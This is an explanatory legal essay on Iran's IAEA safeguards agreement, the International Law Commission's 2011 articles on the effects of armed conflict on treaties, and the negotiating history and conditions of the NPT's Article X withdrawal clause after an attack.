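# War, nuclear safeguards agreements and withdrawal from the NPT after an attack

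## Safeguards agreements, the NPT and the ways out of a treaty

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February 2026 that armed attacks and continuing threats had made normal nuclear inspections "legally untenable", according to the Agency's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The Agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its inspection agreement "under any circumstances", a position it restated that June in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

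This disagreement involves two linked treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between a single state and the IAEA that sets out what the state will report about its nuclear material and what inspectors may see. Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and visits that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

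### The bargain in the NPT

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) separates five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from all its other members. Under Article II, the other members agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article IV protects their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

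Peaceful and military nuclear programs use much of the same equipment. Gas centrifuges can produce both low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Other states would therefore find it hard to rely on a promise under Article II alone, and Article III adds verification. It requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all the relevant nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere.

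Article III commits the state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and to accept the safeguards set out in it. Inspections therefore take place under a second treaty, which has different parties. The IAEA is not a party to the NPT, and the United States is not a party to Iran's safeguards agreement. Lawyers therefore ask separately whether a failure to comply with the agreement also breaches the NPT. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) addresses this question for comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs), the kind the NPT requires.

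### What the agreement requires

The IAEA drew up a standard text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Iran signed its version in June 1973, and it entered into force on 15 May 1974. The Agency published it as INFCIRC/214, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). It follows the model closely, often word for word, so most of what is true of Iran's agreement is also true of other states' comprehensive agreements.

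Safeguards are based on bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and keeps an account for each. It must report every change in the stock within thirty days of the end of the month in which the change occurred, and must send a further report within thirty days of each physical stocktaking. The Agency then compares the books with the stock. If an area began with 100 kg of uranium, received 40 kg and shipped out 30 kg, the book total is 110 kg; if the stocktaking finds 108 kg, then 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". Measurement error alone produces small differences, so the Agency must also give the limits of accuracy of its figures. After an air strike, the books up to the day of the attack survive, but nobody can weigh material under a collapsed hall to compare it with them.

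The state must also supply design information, which covers each facility's purpose, layout and flow of material. Inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches the description. The detailed rules are in a companion document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which under Article 39 the two sides can change only by agreement. In 2007, and again in 2021, Iran nonetheless announced that it would stop applying modified Code 3.1, the rule in the Subsidiary Arrangements that requires design information as soon as a state decides to build a facility. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreement does not allow a state to modify or suspend any part of those arrangements on its own. In 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser called Iran's failure to provide the information inconsistent with its obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that this in itself amounted to non-compliance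 with the safeguards agreement.

Inspections check the reports against reality, and the agreement provides for three sorts:

- **Ad hoc inspections** verify the state's initial declaration and later changes to it, and material entering or leaving the country.
- **Routine inspections** verify the regular accounts. Inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records.
- **Special inspections** go beyond the routine effort or the usual places. The Agency may seek one to verify a special report, or when it considers the state's information inadequate.

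The agreement limits the IAEA as well as Iran. Inspectors normally give between 24 hours' and a week's notice of a routine visit, though the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year (one sixth of a "man-year"). Iran may also object to individual inspectors, but repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

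Article 68 is one of the two provisions that bear most directly on a state under attack. It requires a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads the government to believe that it has, or may have, lost nuclear material above an agreed limit. It also requires one if the containment around the material has changed unexpectedly, so that unauthorized removal has become possible. A bombed storage site could plausibly meet either condition, and the Agency has relied on Article 68 in asking Iran to account for its damaged facilities. The article leaves some room for argument, because the duty to report a loss depends on what the government believes has happened.

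Under Article 76(d), if Iran concludes that "unusual circumstances require extended limitations on access", it and the Agency must promptly make arrangements that allow the Agency to do its work in light of those limitations. The Agency's Director General then reports the arrangement to the Board. This is the closest the agreement comes to a rule for emergencies, and it seems to call for altered inspections rather than none. It does not settle what happens if the two sides fail to agree, or if a site is too badly damaged for any workable arrangement.

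### Disputes, the Board and the Security Council

Articles 20 to 22 set out how to settle disagreements. Either side can require consultations, and Iran can ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement's interpretation or application. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both. Neither can block the process by declining to name an arbitrator, because the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Such a tribunal appears able to hear a dispute over whether an attack excuses a state from inspections.

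Arbitrators cannot, however, review a finding that the Board makes under Article 19, or any action the Board takes based on it. Under that article, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it concludes that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. The threshold is low because the Board need not find that any material is missing. The reason the Agency cannot verify this is also not part of the test, so Article 19 can apply as readily to a state whose plants have been destroyed as to one that has shut inspectors out. The Board can still take an attack into account when deciding what to do next, since reporting is optional and the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. In urgent cases, Article 18 allows the Board to call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending.

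The Board is a political body of 35 member states. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, stresses that the Agency's staff make technical assessments, the Director General passes them on, and the Board decides whether they amount to "non-compliance". The term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements and has no agreed definition. A finding of non-compliance does not establish that a state has a secret weapons programme.

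A finding of non-compliance does, however, trigger a duty that Article 19 alone does not. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and counts six cases of non-compliance up to that year. In practice, the Board has decided for itself when to report. It found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it the following February. It found Iran non-compliant again on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes, but took almost fifteen months to report it. The reporting resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, France, Germany and the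 United Kingdom described reporting as mandatory but acknowledged that the Board had repeatedly deferred it.

Reporting matters because the Agency cannot force a state to admit inspectors, while the Security Council can impose binding demands and sanctions. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council adopted resolutions requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate with the Agency's investigation. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Two of them, Russia and China, voted against the 2026 report, and Murphy judged concrete action by the Council unlikely.

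### No clause on war

None of the 98 articles in Iran's agreement deals with war, armed attack or occupation. Article 14 does allow a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid (submarine propulsion is the usual example), provided that it makes an arrangement with the Agency and builds no weapon with the material. But the article does not cover what an enemy does to a state's nuclear material.

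Under Article 26, Iran's safeguards agreement "shall remain in force as long as Iran is party to the Treaty", meaning the NPT. The model text has the same rule for every state. The agreement has no notice period or exit clause of its own, so a state cannot renounce it and remain an NPT member in good standing. It remains in force while the state is a member, even if no inspector enters the country for years. If the state leaves the NPT, the agreement ends too, and so does the Agency's right under it to inspect material that the state acquired as a member.

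An attacked state that no longer wants inspectors can withdraw from the NPT under Article X, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice when extraordinary events have jeopardized a country's supreme interests. If the state stays in the treaty but limits or stops inspections, it needs a justification from outside the safeguards agreement.

Article 26 strongly supports the IAEA's position but does not fully prove it. A treaty can be in force without every duty under it being due at a given moment. The Agency reads the agreement as ruling out suspension "under any circumstances", but no sentence in the agreement does so. Where a treaty does not address a question, lawyers turn to the general law of treaties, above all the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention covers only treaties between states, so its rules apply to an agreement between a state and the IAEA as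 customary law.

### Suspension, termination, withdrawal and excused non-performance

Public debate about Iran tends to conflate four situations that are distinct under general treaty law. They differ in what remains of the treaty afterwards and in whether its obligations resume.

**Suspension** pauses the operation of a treaty that remains in force. Before 1974, for example, Iran had accepted IAEA safeguards under narrower agreements, and Article 23 of its newer agreement suspends those safeguards for as long as the newer agreement is in force. Under that wording, the older safeguards would resume if the newer agreement lapsed, assuming that the older agreements still stand. Article 23 also shows that the drafters knew how to provide for a suspension, which counts somewhat against reading an unwritten wartime suspension into the text. This is not decisive, because Article 23 exists to prevent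 two sets of inspections from overlapping, and its drafters may not have had war in mind.

**Termination** ends a treaty permanently. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would proceed after the attacks. Iran declared that arrangement "terminated" two months later. Even by Iran's account, this ended only the Cairo arrangement. The 1974 safeguards agreement was separate and still bound Iran.

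**Withdrawal** is one party's lawful exit from a treaty that continues for the others. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over its members' territory, in November 2020, and the treaty stayed in force for the remaining parties. The NPT also continues when a state leaves it, but that state's safeguards agreement terminates because it has only two parties.

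**Excused non-performance** occurs when a party has a legally accepted reason for failing to do what a treaty requires, and the treaty stays fully in force. The IAEA's conduct is the clearest candidate in the Iranian case. Article 2 gives the Agency an obligation, as well as a right, to ensure that safeguards are applied. The IAEA reported that it stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began on 13 June 2025, and that by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. It did not treat the agreement as suspended, and it returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. An excuse of this kind normally covers only what the obstacle prevents, and only while the obstacle lasts. Danger at one site therefore does not excuse a failure to report on another, and a blocked tunnel does not excuse withholding a written report.

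Iran's letter of February 2026 drew on more than one of these ideas. It called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The first phrase suggests that the duty itself is suspended, and the second that the duty still exists but Iran cannot carry it out. Even if the Agency is right that Iran has no power to suspend the agreement, Iran could still have an excuse for not allowing particular inspections at particular ruined sites.

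## The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on war and treaties

Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open what happens to a treaty when its parties go to war. The fullest attempt at an answer is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011), a set of 18 articles with an annex and a commentary. The International Law Commission (ILC) is a UN body of legal experts that drafts and restates rules of international law, and the Vienna Convention began as one of its drafts.

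The ILC articles are not themselves binding. They cover the NPT, which is a treaty between states, but not agreements between a state and an international organisation, such as safeguards agreements. Lawyers can therefore apply the articles to inspections only by analogy.

### How the older rule gave way

Under the older customary rule, war ended all treaties between the belligerents, and the victors decided afterwards which ones to revive, according to Ackermann (2013). In 1817 the British High Court of Admiralty held in *The Louis* that treaties are "perishable things" whose obligations end with the first hostility. The rule never applied to treaties on the conduct of war, because they would have had no use if war ended them.

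Zrilič treats the Lieber Code, the US government's 1863 instructions to its army, as the turning point. But the US Supreme Court had departed from the strict rule forty years earlier, when it held that war at most suspends treaties that grant permanent rights and aim to cover war as well as peace. In 1929 the same court found broad agreement that boundary treaties and the right of foreigners to keep holding land survive a war, but that treaties of friendship and alliance do not, because of their "political character". After the Second World War, the British and US governments considered that technical and non-political multilateral treaties had remained in force, and that the war had interrupted their operation only between enemies.

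None of this directly helps the NPT much, since a treaty about who may have nuclear weapons is plainly political. The law was also hard to find. In 1921 Cecil Hurst, then legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, complained that this was one of the questions on which textbooks were least helpful (quoted in Santos Vara 2006).

The clearest break came with the Institute of International Law's *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985), a resolution by a private association of leading international lawyers. It declared that the outbreak of an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the warring parties. The Institute admitted that state practice was "not uniform" and presented its text as an affirmation of principles. Several ILC articles closely follow the resolution.

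### From Article 73 to the 2011 text

The ILC had deliberately avoided the subject when it drafted the Vienna Convention. It concluded in 1963 that any study of war and treaties would require it to consider whether the UN Charter allowed the use of force in a given war. Governments then added Article 73 at the Vienna conference to leave the matter open.

The Commission returned to the subject in 2004 and appointed Ian Brownlie, a British scholar, as special rapporteur, the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate. It adopted a first version of the articles in 2008. After Brownlie resigned, Lucius Caflisch, a Swiss professor, took over in 2009 and revised the text in response to governments' comments. The Commission adopted the final version in 2011. Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* is a short guide to that version.

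Caflisch (2011) advised against turning the articles into a treaty straight away, arguing in *Note on the recommendation to be made to the General Assembly* that states at war are anxious about their freedom of action and may not want to accept rules about their treaties in advance. A failed conference would also discredit the Commission's work. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011), and commended them to governments without deciding what final form they should take. Six years later, the UN General Assembly's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017) invited states to use the articles "as a reference whenever appropriate" and put off further discussion to "an appropriate time".

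### The order of questions

The basic rule, in Article 3, is that an armed conflict "does not ipso facto terminate or suspend the operation of treaties". *Ipso facto* means by that fact alone. The rule applies between enemies, and between a state at war and one that is not. A government therefore cannot treat its treaty obligations as having lapsed simply because it has been attacked.

In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that it chose not to include in the articles a positive presumption that treaties continue, because such a presumption might not reflect existing law. Zrilič describes the articles as embedding a presumption of survival, which goes further than the Commission did.

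Iran was among the governments that wanted the stronger version. In the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2010), it "fully supports the presumption of legal stability and continuity of treaty relations" and asks the Commission to rewrite Article 3 affirmatively. The comments arrived too late for Caflisch to use in his report that year. He had already rejected the same suggestion from another state as out of keeping with reality, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3051st meeting* (2010). Iran's comments are in tension with its claim in 2026 that attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable". But they do not bind it, and a state can believe that war in general leaves treaties in force while arguing that self-defence allows it to suspend one.

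War does not by itself decide whether a treaty stays in force, so the articles set out a sequence for answering that question. Under Article 4, a treaty's own provisions on armed conflict apply if it has any. If it has none, Article 5 calls for ordinary treaty interpretation, which looks at the text in its context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Commission left out any direct reference to the parties' intentions, in part because drafters rarely indicate what they wanted to happen in a war.

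Only if interpretation gives no clear answer does Article 6 come in. It asks whether a treaty is "susceptible to termination, withdrawal or suspension" and names two groups of factors:

- **The nature of the treaty**, which covers its subject, its purpose, its content and how many parties it has.
- **The characteristics of the conflict**, such as its territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration. In a civil war, the degree of outside involvement also counts.

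The list of factors is open-ended, and the Commission did not assign them weights. On the number of parties, it suggested only that, as a matter of policy, treaties with many parties outside the conflict should be disrupted less.

### Arms control and the annex

Article 7 refers to an annex listing twelve types of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, in whole or in part. They cover the law of armed conflict; boundaries and other permanent regimes; multilateral law-making; international criminal justice; friendship, commerce and private rights; human rights; the environment; international watercourses; aquifers; the founding treaties of international organisations; the peaceful settlement of disputes; and diplomatic and consular relations.

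The International Law Commission's list of treaties presumed to continue during armed conflict does not include arms control treaties, and its commentary gives no reason for this. The omission does not imply that such treaties lapse. The Commission describes the list as "purely indicative" and its effect as a set of rebuttable presumptions, so an arms control treaty is assessed under Article 6 without a presumption that it continues.

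A lawyer arguing that the NPT belongs under one of the listed headings would probably choose law-making treaties. However, the commentary relies on a definition by the British jurist Arnold McNair that covers treaties creating general rules "without creating an international regime, status, or system". The NPT arguably falls outside this definition because it has two classes of member and a system of inspections. The British and US practice behind the heading also concerned non-political treaties.

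Treaties that create permanent regimes are a better comparison for the NPT. McNair pointed out that the treaties guaranteeing the neutrality of Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg were "certainly political" but survived war because their object was a permanent system. The NPT also sets up a lasting system, though it is less permanent than a frontier because members can withdraw under Article X.

The IAEA's Statute fits the annex much more easily. It is the founding treaty of an international organisation, and the Commission's general position is that armed conflict does not affect such treaties. The Board of Governors therefore keeps its powers and its duty to report non-compliance when members of the Agency are at war with each other. The arbitration clause in a safeguards agreement resembles another type of treaty listed in the annex, treaties on the settlement of disputes, and the commentary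 accepts that individual provisions of a treaty may imply their own survival.

### Notice, partial suspension and revival

Under Article 9, a state that wants to use a war as grounds for suspending or leaving a treaty must notify the other parties. The notice takes effect when they receive it, unless it names a later date. The other parties may object within a "reasonable time"; the Commission set no fixed deadline because it thought one unrealistic during a war. If someone objects, the states concerned must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, arbitration or a court, and the question remains open until they reach one. A state that gives no notice remains bound, because Article 3 leaves the treaty in operation.

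Under Article 12, a state can also lose the right to suspend a treaty if, knowing the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it does. A government that kept filing nuclear material reports for a year after an attack would have trouble arguing later that the attack had suspended its duty to file them. The Commission advises states not to make such commitments until the war's effects on the treaty are reasonably clear.

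Suspension normally covers the whole treaty. Article 11 allows a state to suspend only some clauses, but on three conditions, which the Commission copied from the Vienna Convention:

- The clauses can be separated from the rest in their application.
- Accepting them was not an essential basis of the other side's consent to the treaty.
- Continuing with the remainder would not be unjust.

Under Article 10, a state also remains bound by any duty it has independently of the treaty. This does little to preserve safeguards, because the duty to admit IAEA inspectors comes from agreements, not customary international law.

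After the war, states may agree to revive treaties that ended. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy gave each Allied power six months to notify Italy of the treaties it wanted to revive. A treaty that was only suspended is easier to restore. Under Article 13, any party may call for it to resume, and the outcome depends on the factors in Article 6. In the Commission's view, the factors that justified suspension no longer apply once the conflict is over.

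### Self-defence, aggression and the Security Council

Article 14 is the provision most favourable to a state under attack. A state exercising its right of self-defence under the UN Charter may suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". A clear example would be a treaty that lets the attacker's air force use the victim's airfields. The Commission did not want an aggressor that had broken the Charter's most basic rule to be able to hold its victim to every other rule.

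The International Law Commission's commentary narrows the right of self-defence in Article 14. A state may use it only to suspend a treaty, not to terminate it, and it does not override treaties designed to apply in war. Articles 6 and 7 still apply. The Commission mainly had in mind treaties between aggressor and victim, though it did not exclude the victim's treaties with third states. An attacked state that invoked Article 14 against the IAEA would fall into that less likely category. It would also have to show that admitting inspectors was incompatible with defending itself, which depends on the facts of each case.

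Austria did not object to the principle but criticised the drafting. In comments that the International Law Commission published in 2010, it warned that the provision could be read as covering any treaty, and asked whether the conditions for partial suspension applied to it. The final commentary addresses the first concern but does not answer the question about partial suspension, which matters because a state under attack is more likely to want to stop certain inspections than to suspend the entire agreement.

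Article 15 bars a state that commits aggression from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty because of the resulting war if it would benefit from doing so. An NPT member that attacked another member's nuclear plants could not use the war to escape its own treaty duties. But whether a state counts as an aggressor depends in practice on the Security Council, and until the Council decides, the accused state may proceed under the ordinary rules. A finding of aggression is very unlikely when a permanent member carries out or supports the attack, because that member can veto it.

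Article 16 preserves the effect of Security Council decisions, which prevail over other treaty obligations under Article 103 of the Charter. If the Council ordered a state to cooperate with the IAEA, that order would stand even if the state had validly suspended its safeguards agreement. Iran objected to this article in 2010, arguing that the Council cannot require states to breach treaties and must itself act within the Charter.

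Article 18 leaves in place the other grounds for ending or suspending a treaty under general law, including material breach, impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances.

### Agreements with an international organisation

Under Article 1, the articles cover "relations between States under a treaty". The Commission left out agreements with international organisations because including them would have made the work much more complex for little benefit, since organisations rarely fight wars. Governments disagreed on this, and Caflisch told the Commission in 2010 that including such agreements would require new research and cause considerable delay. The Commission applied the exclusion even in its annex entry on international criminal courts, which leaves out the tribunals that the UN set up by agreement with Cambodia, Lebanon and Sierra Leone.

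Article 74 of the 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties between states and international organisations leaves open how hostilities between states affect treaties, much as Article 73 of the 1969 Convention does. The 1986 Convention has also never entered into force.

The articles could apply only by analogy, which the International Law Commission accepts in its commentary as a possibility for some provisions. It had in mind an organisation that is outside a conflict but has a treaty with a state involved in it. The IAEA is in that position when another country bombs a state it inspects.

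In 2007 the International Law Commission asked selected organisations how armed conflict affected their treaties. The IAEA, which had safeguards agreements with states across the world, replied that it had no comments. The replies appear in the Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2008).

The closest precedent in the file is the main example in the European Commission's answer. In November 1991 the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia because of the fighting there. The importer Racke later brought a case in Germany, and the German court asked the European Court of Justice whether the suspension was valid. The European Court upheld it in 1998 because circumstances had changed and it saw no point in trade preferences for a country that was breaking up. The European Commission concluded that war had not affected the agreement automatically and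 had only given the Community a reason to act, which matches Article 3. It also thought that the Community could draw on the articles even if they did not formally cover its treaties.

The precedent only partly helps an attacked state. Trade preferences had lost their purpose in a collapsing Yugoslavia, whereas inspectors have more to establish after an attack on a nuclear site than before it. The judgment is more useful to such a state on procedure, because the court held that the specific notice requirements in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention are not part of customary law. Article 9 of the ILC articles adapts those requirements, so a state that suspended a treaty without following each step could argue that it had broken no binding rule.

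### A worked example: the Article 6 factors after an attack

Suppose two weeks of air strikes destroy the enrichment plants of a non-nuclear-weapon state. A ceasefire follows, but the attacker threatens to strike again. Enriched uranium may be under the rubble or may have been moved. The government remains in the NPT but announces that it is suspending inspections.

Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreement has a clause on war, so Article 4 does not settle whether the safeguards agreement continues during war. Interpretation under Article 5 gives more guidance. The agreement remains in force as long as the state is an NPT member, requires special reports on possible losses, and provides for adjusted arrangements when unusual circumstances limit access. A tribunal could reasonably find from these provisions alone that the agreement continues. It would need to consider the factors in Article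 6 only if it found the provisions inconclusive.

The NPT's purpose is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a state that has just been bombed has more reason than most to want one. If the ban lapsed on attack, it would fail when other members most needed it. The treaty's content also supports keeping the ban in force, because Article X already provides for emergencies by allowing withdrawal on notice, which counts against an unwritten right to suspend. The treaty also has about 190 parties, nearly all outside the conflict.

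Austria raised a further difficulty about multilateral treaties in general. Some consist of bundles of two-way exchanges, while under others each party owes its obligations to all the rest. A state can stop trading with its attacker and still trade with everyone else, but it cannot build a nuclear weapon in relation to one NPT member only. On these factors, the NPT does not appear open to suspension. Two weeks of strikes on one country count for little against them, and even a long war would probably not be enough.

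The safeguards agreement's purpose again favours continuity, because the uranium's whereabouts are least certain after the strikes. The number of parties gives less support, since there are only two, although every other NPT member relies on the results. The Agency is also not a belligerent. The International Law Commission cautions against assuming that war affects a treaty with an outsider in the same way as a treaty between belligerents. Austria argued that the law of peace continues to govern a warring state's relations with third states.

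The attacked state's best argument rests on the content of the agreement. Safeguards require people to enter buildings, weigh material and break seals, which is hard or dangerous at a site that has been bombed and may be bombed again. The intensity of the strikes therefore matters more for a safeguards agreement than for the NPT. In 2010, Iran itself objected to including the nature and extent of a conflict as a factor, because it feared this would suggest that treaties become easier to suspend as the fighting worsens.

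Even so, the argument shows only that the state cannot perform certain duties at certain places for a time, which supports excused non-performance better than suspension. The state could not suspend only the inspections, because Article 11 does not let a party suspend clauses that were an essential basis of the other party's consent, and the IAEA would hardly have agreed to a safeguards agreement without inspections. The state would have to suspend the whole agreement, which is much harder to justify by damage to some of its sites.

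The suspension would also become harder to justify if the ceasefire holds, because the government would have to show that the armed conflict is still going on. The articles define armed conflict as a situation in which states resort to armed force, and the commentary extends this to occupation and blockade without fighting. Neither mentions threats. On balance, the safeguards agreement also continues, though this is less clear than for the NPT.

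### Criticism and use of the articles

China's representative told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2011 that the articles rested mainly on US and British practice, which undermined the claim that they apply universally, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. Caflisch replied that the Commission had made a "considerable effort" to consider state practice. The Commission partly concedes China's point in its commentary, which describes the annex as reflecting "particularly United States practice". It expects little further evidence from governments.

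The evidence it did find is inconsistent. In 1943 France's highest civil court held that war had not suspended a 1930 treaty giving Italians and French people equal rights as tenants. In 1949 the same court, sitting in full, held that the treaty had lapsed when war began.

Austria objected mainly that the factors that became Article 6 were vague. It pointed out that the state at war applies them to itself and has wide discretion in doing so. In the worked example, for instance, a government under attack could give more weight to intensity and content than an outsider would. Caflisch accepted that the core of the text was controversial. He wrote in his 2011 note that most of the articles draw on settled law in neighbouring fields, but he excepted Articles 1 to 7 and the annex, which decide whether a treaty survives.

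Courts and governments appear to have rarely relied on the articles. The national decisions cited in the commentary come mostly from disputes over the two world wars, long before the ILC took up the subject. Much of the modern practice the Commission reviewed concerned changed circumstances or impossibility of performance. Ukraine's 2025 suspension of the landmine ban treaty is a rare recent case of a state at war suspending an arms treaty.

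Some of the articles carry more authority than others. Article 3 carries the most, because the Institute of International Law, leading textbooks and most modern courts had accepted its rule, that war does not automatically suspend treaties, before 2011. A government that claimed otherwise would have almost no support. The factors in Article 6 are more like a list of points to argue, and neither the IAEA nor an attacked state could rely on them to settle a dispute over inspections.

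## The NPT withdrawal clause and who judges its conditions

If war leaves the NPT in force, an attacked state that wants to leave the treaty must withdraw under Article X. The article's first paragraph gives each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", a right to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of the events.

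Lawyers mostly agree on how a state gives notice, but they disagree about who decides whether events meet the treaty's conditions for withdrawal. Some hold that the withdrawing state is the only judge, while others hold that the remaining parties and the Security Council can examine its reasons and find them inadequate. Both sides cite the drafting history, which starts with an earlier treaty.

### The test ban compromise of 1963

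In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, Shaker (1980) traces the withdrawal clause in Article X to the one in the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated that earlier treaty in Moscow in the summer of 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The Americans and the British arrived with a draft that listed the grounds for leaving:

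- Another party had failed to fulfil its obligations.
- A state outside the treaty had carried out nuclear explosions that might jeopardize the withdrawing party's security.
- Nuclear explosions had taken place and nobody could tell which state was responsible.

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that a state that wanted to leave could also have asked for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. George Bunn helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

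The Soviet delegation thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary. In its view, any state could already disregard a treaty that went against its supreme interests, and writing the right down might imply that it did not otherwise exist. The Americans needed an explicit right to withdraw to get the treaty through the Senate, where some members might want to resume testing if China began. The words "in exercising its national sovereignty" allowed Moscow to describe the clause as recognising an inherent right, while still giving Washington a clear written rule.

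Shaker agrees with commentators who regard those words as part of a hasty political bargain rather than a principle of treaty law. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention supports that reading, because it generally bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

The Soviet side did not dispute the grounds in the Western draft, but it wanted to avoid alluding too directly to China. Partly for this reason, the negotiators replaced the list with "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter, a phrase whose vagueness now troubles lawyers. The discarded list still shows that the negotiators had in mind conduct by other states, particularly cheating and nuclear tests.

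### Looser and tighter exits in Geneva

The NPT negotiations took place mainly in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. The first American draft, of August 1965, kept the withdrawal clause from the test ban treaty and added requirements to notify the Security Council and to state the extraordinary events. The Soviet draft of the following month repeated the test ban clause without additions. The American version went into the identical drafts that the two governments presented in August 1967, and every later attempt to amend it failed.

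Several of those attempts would have made it easier to leave the treaty. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) set out the wording in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. Brazil wanted a state to be able to withdraw over circumstances that "may arise" and that "may affect" its supreme interest. Nigeria proposed that a state could leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if another state's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that this would delay ratification. In March 1968, Nigeria proposed allowing withdrawal over "important international developments" that were likely to jeopardize a country's "national interests", a lower bar than supreme interests. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to count as a ground for withdrawal.

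Other governments thought the withdrawal clause was already too broad. Tanzania feared that it would be abused, and Ghana found it strange that a treaty meant to make states feel secure should contain such a loophole. Egypt objected to making withdrawal a matter of "absolute discretionary power". It wanted states to be able to leave only in response to a breach or non-application of the treaty, or to a third state's supply of nuclear weapons to another.

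The final text requires that events "have jeopardized" a state's supreme interests. Brazil proposed a version that covered future harm, but the negotiators did not adopt it. A government whose nuclear plant has been destroyed can therefore meet the requirement more easily than one that only expects an attack, although the second could argue that a serious threat is itself an event.

West Germany and Italy also influenced the clause. Both worried that NATO might dissolve and leave them without American nuclear protection, and disliked giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely while the nuclear powers made no matching promise to disarm. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the right to withdraw and the conference to review the treaty's operation were partly concessions to the two countries.

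The two additions to the test ban formula also drew objections. Brazil argued that the UN Charter gave the Security Council functions concerning peace and security, but no part in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it considered the content a matter for the withdrawing government alone. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said that the other parties should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself, and that receiving them would help the Council do its work. In the passages that Bunn and Timerbaev quote, neither the American nor the Soviet delegate claimed that the Council could reject the reasons.

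### What counts as an extraordinary event

Neither superpower wanted to define in advance exactly what the phrase covered, but negotiators and officials gave fairly concrete examples. American officials stressed violations by other parties. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, also mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. Some non-nuclear states thought that blatant disregard of the treaty's disarmament aims might qualify.

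Rusk's mention of war helps an attacked state, but the governments seem to have given little thought to attacks with conventional weapons. In April 1968 an Australian official, Pritchett (1968), wrote in *Minute from Pritchett to Plimsoll* that one weakness of the treaty was that it would stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons "to deal with a conventional threat". The nuclear powers were offering a Security Council resolution to reassure states that gave up the bomb, but it covered only nuclear aggression and nuclear threats. Pritchett expected that this could put pressure on Article X. A state attacked with conventional bombs is in the position he described.

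Later lawyers have tried to define each phrase more precisely. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, takes "extraordinary" to mean outside the normal course of international relations. A foreseeable event can still qualify, since many governments in the negotiations accepted that another party's breach could justify leaving, and any party to a treaty can foresee a breach. "Supreme interests" most naturally means a country's security.

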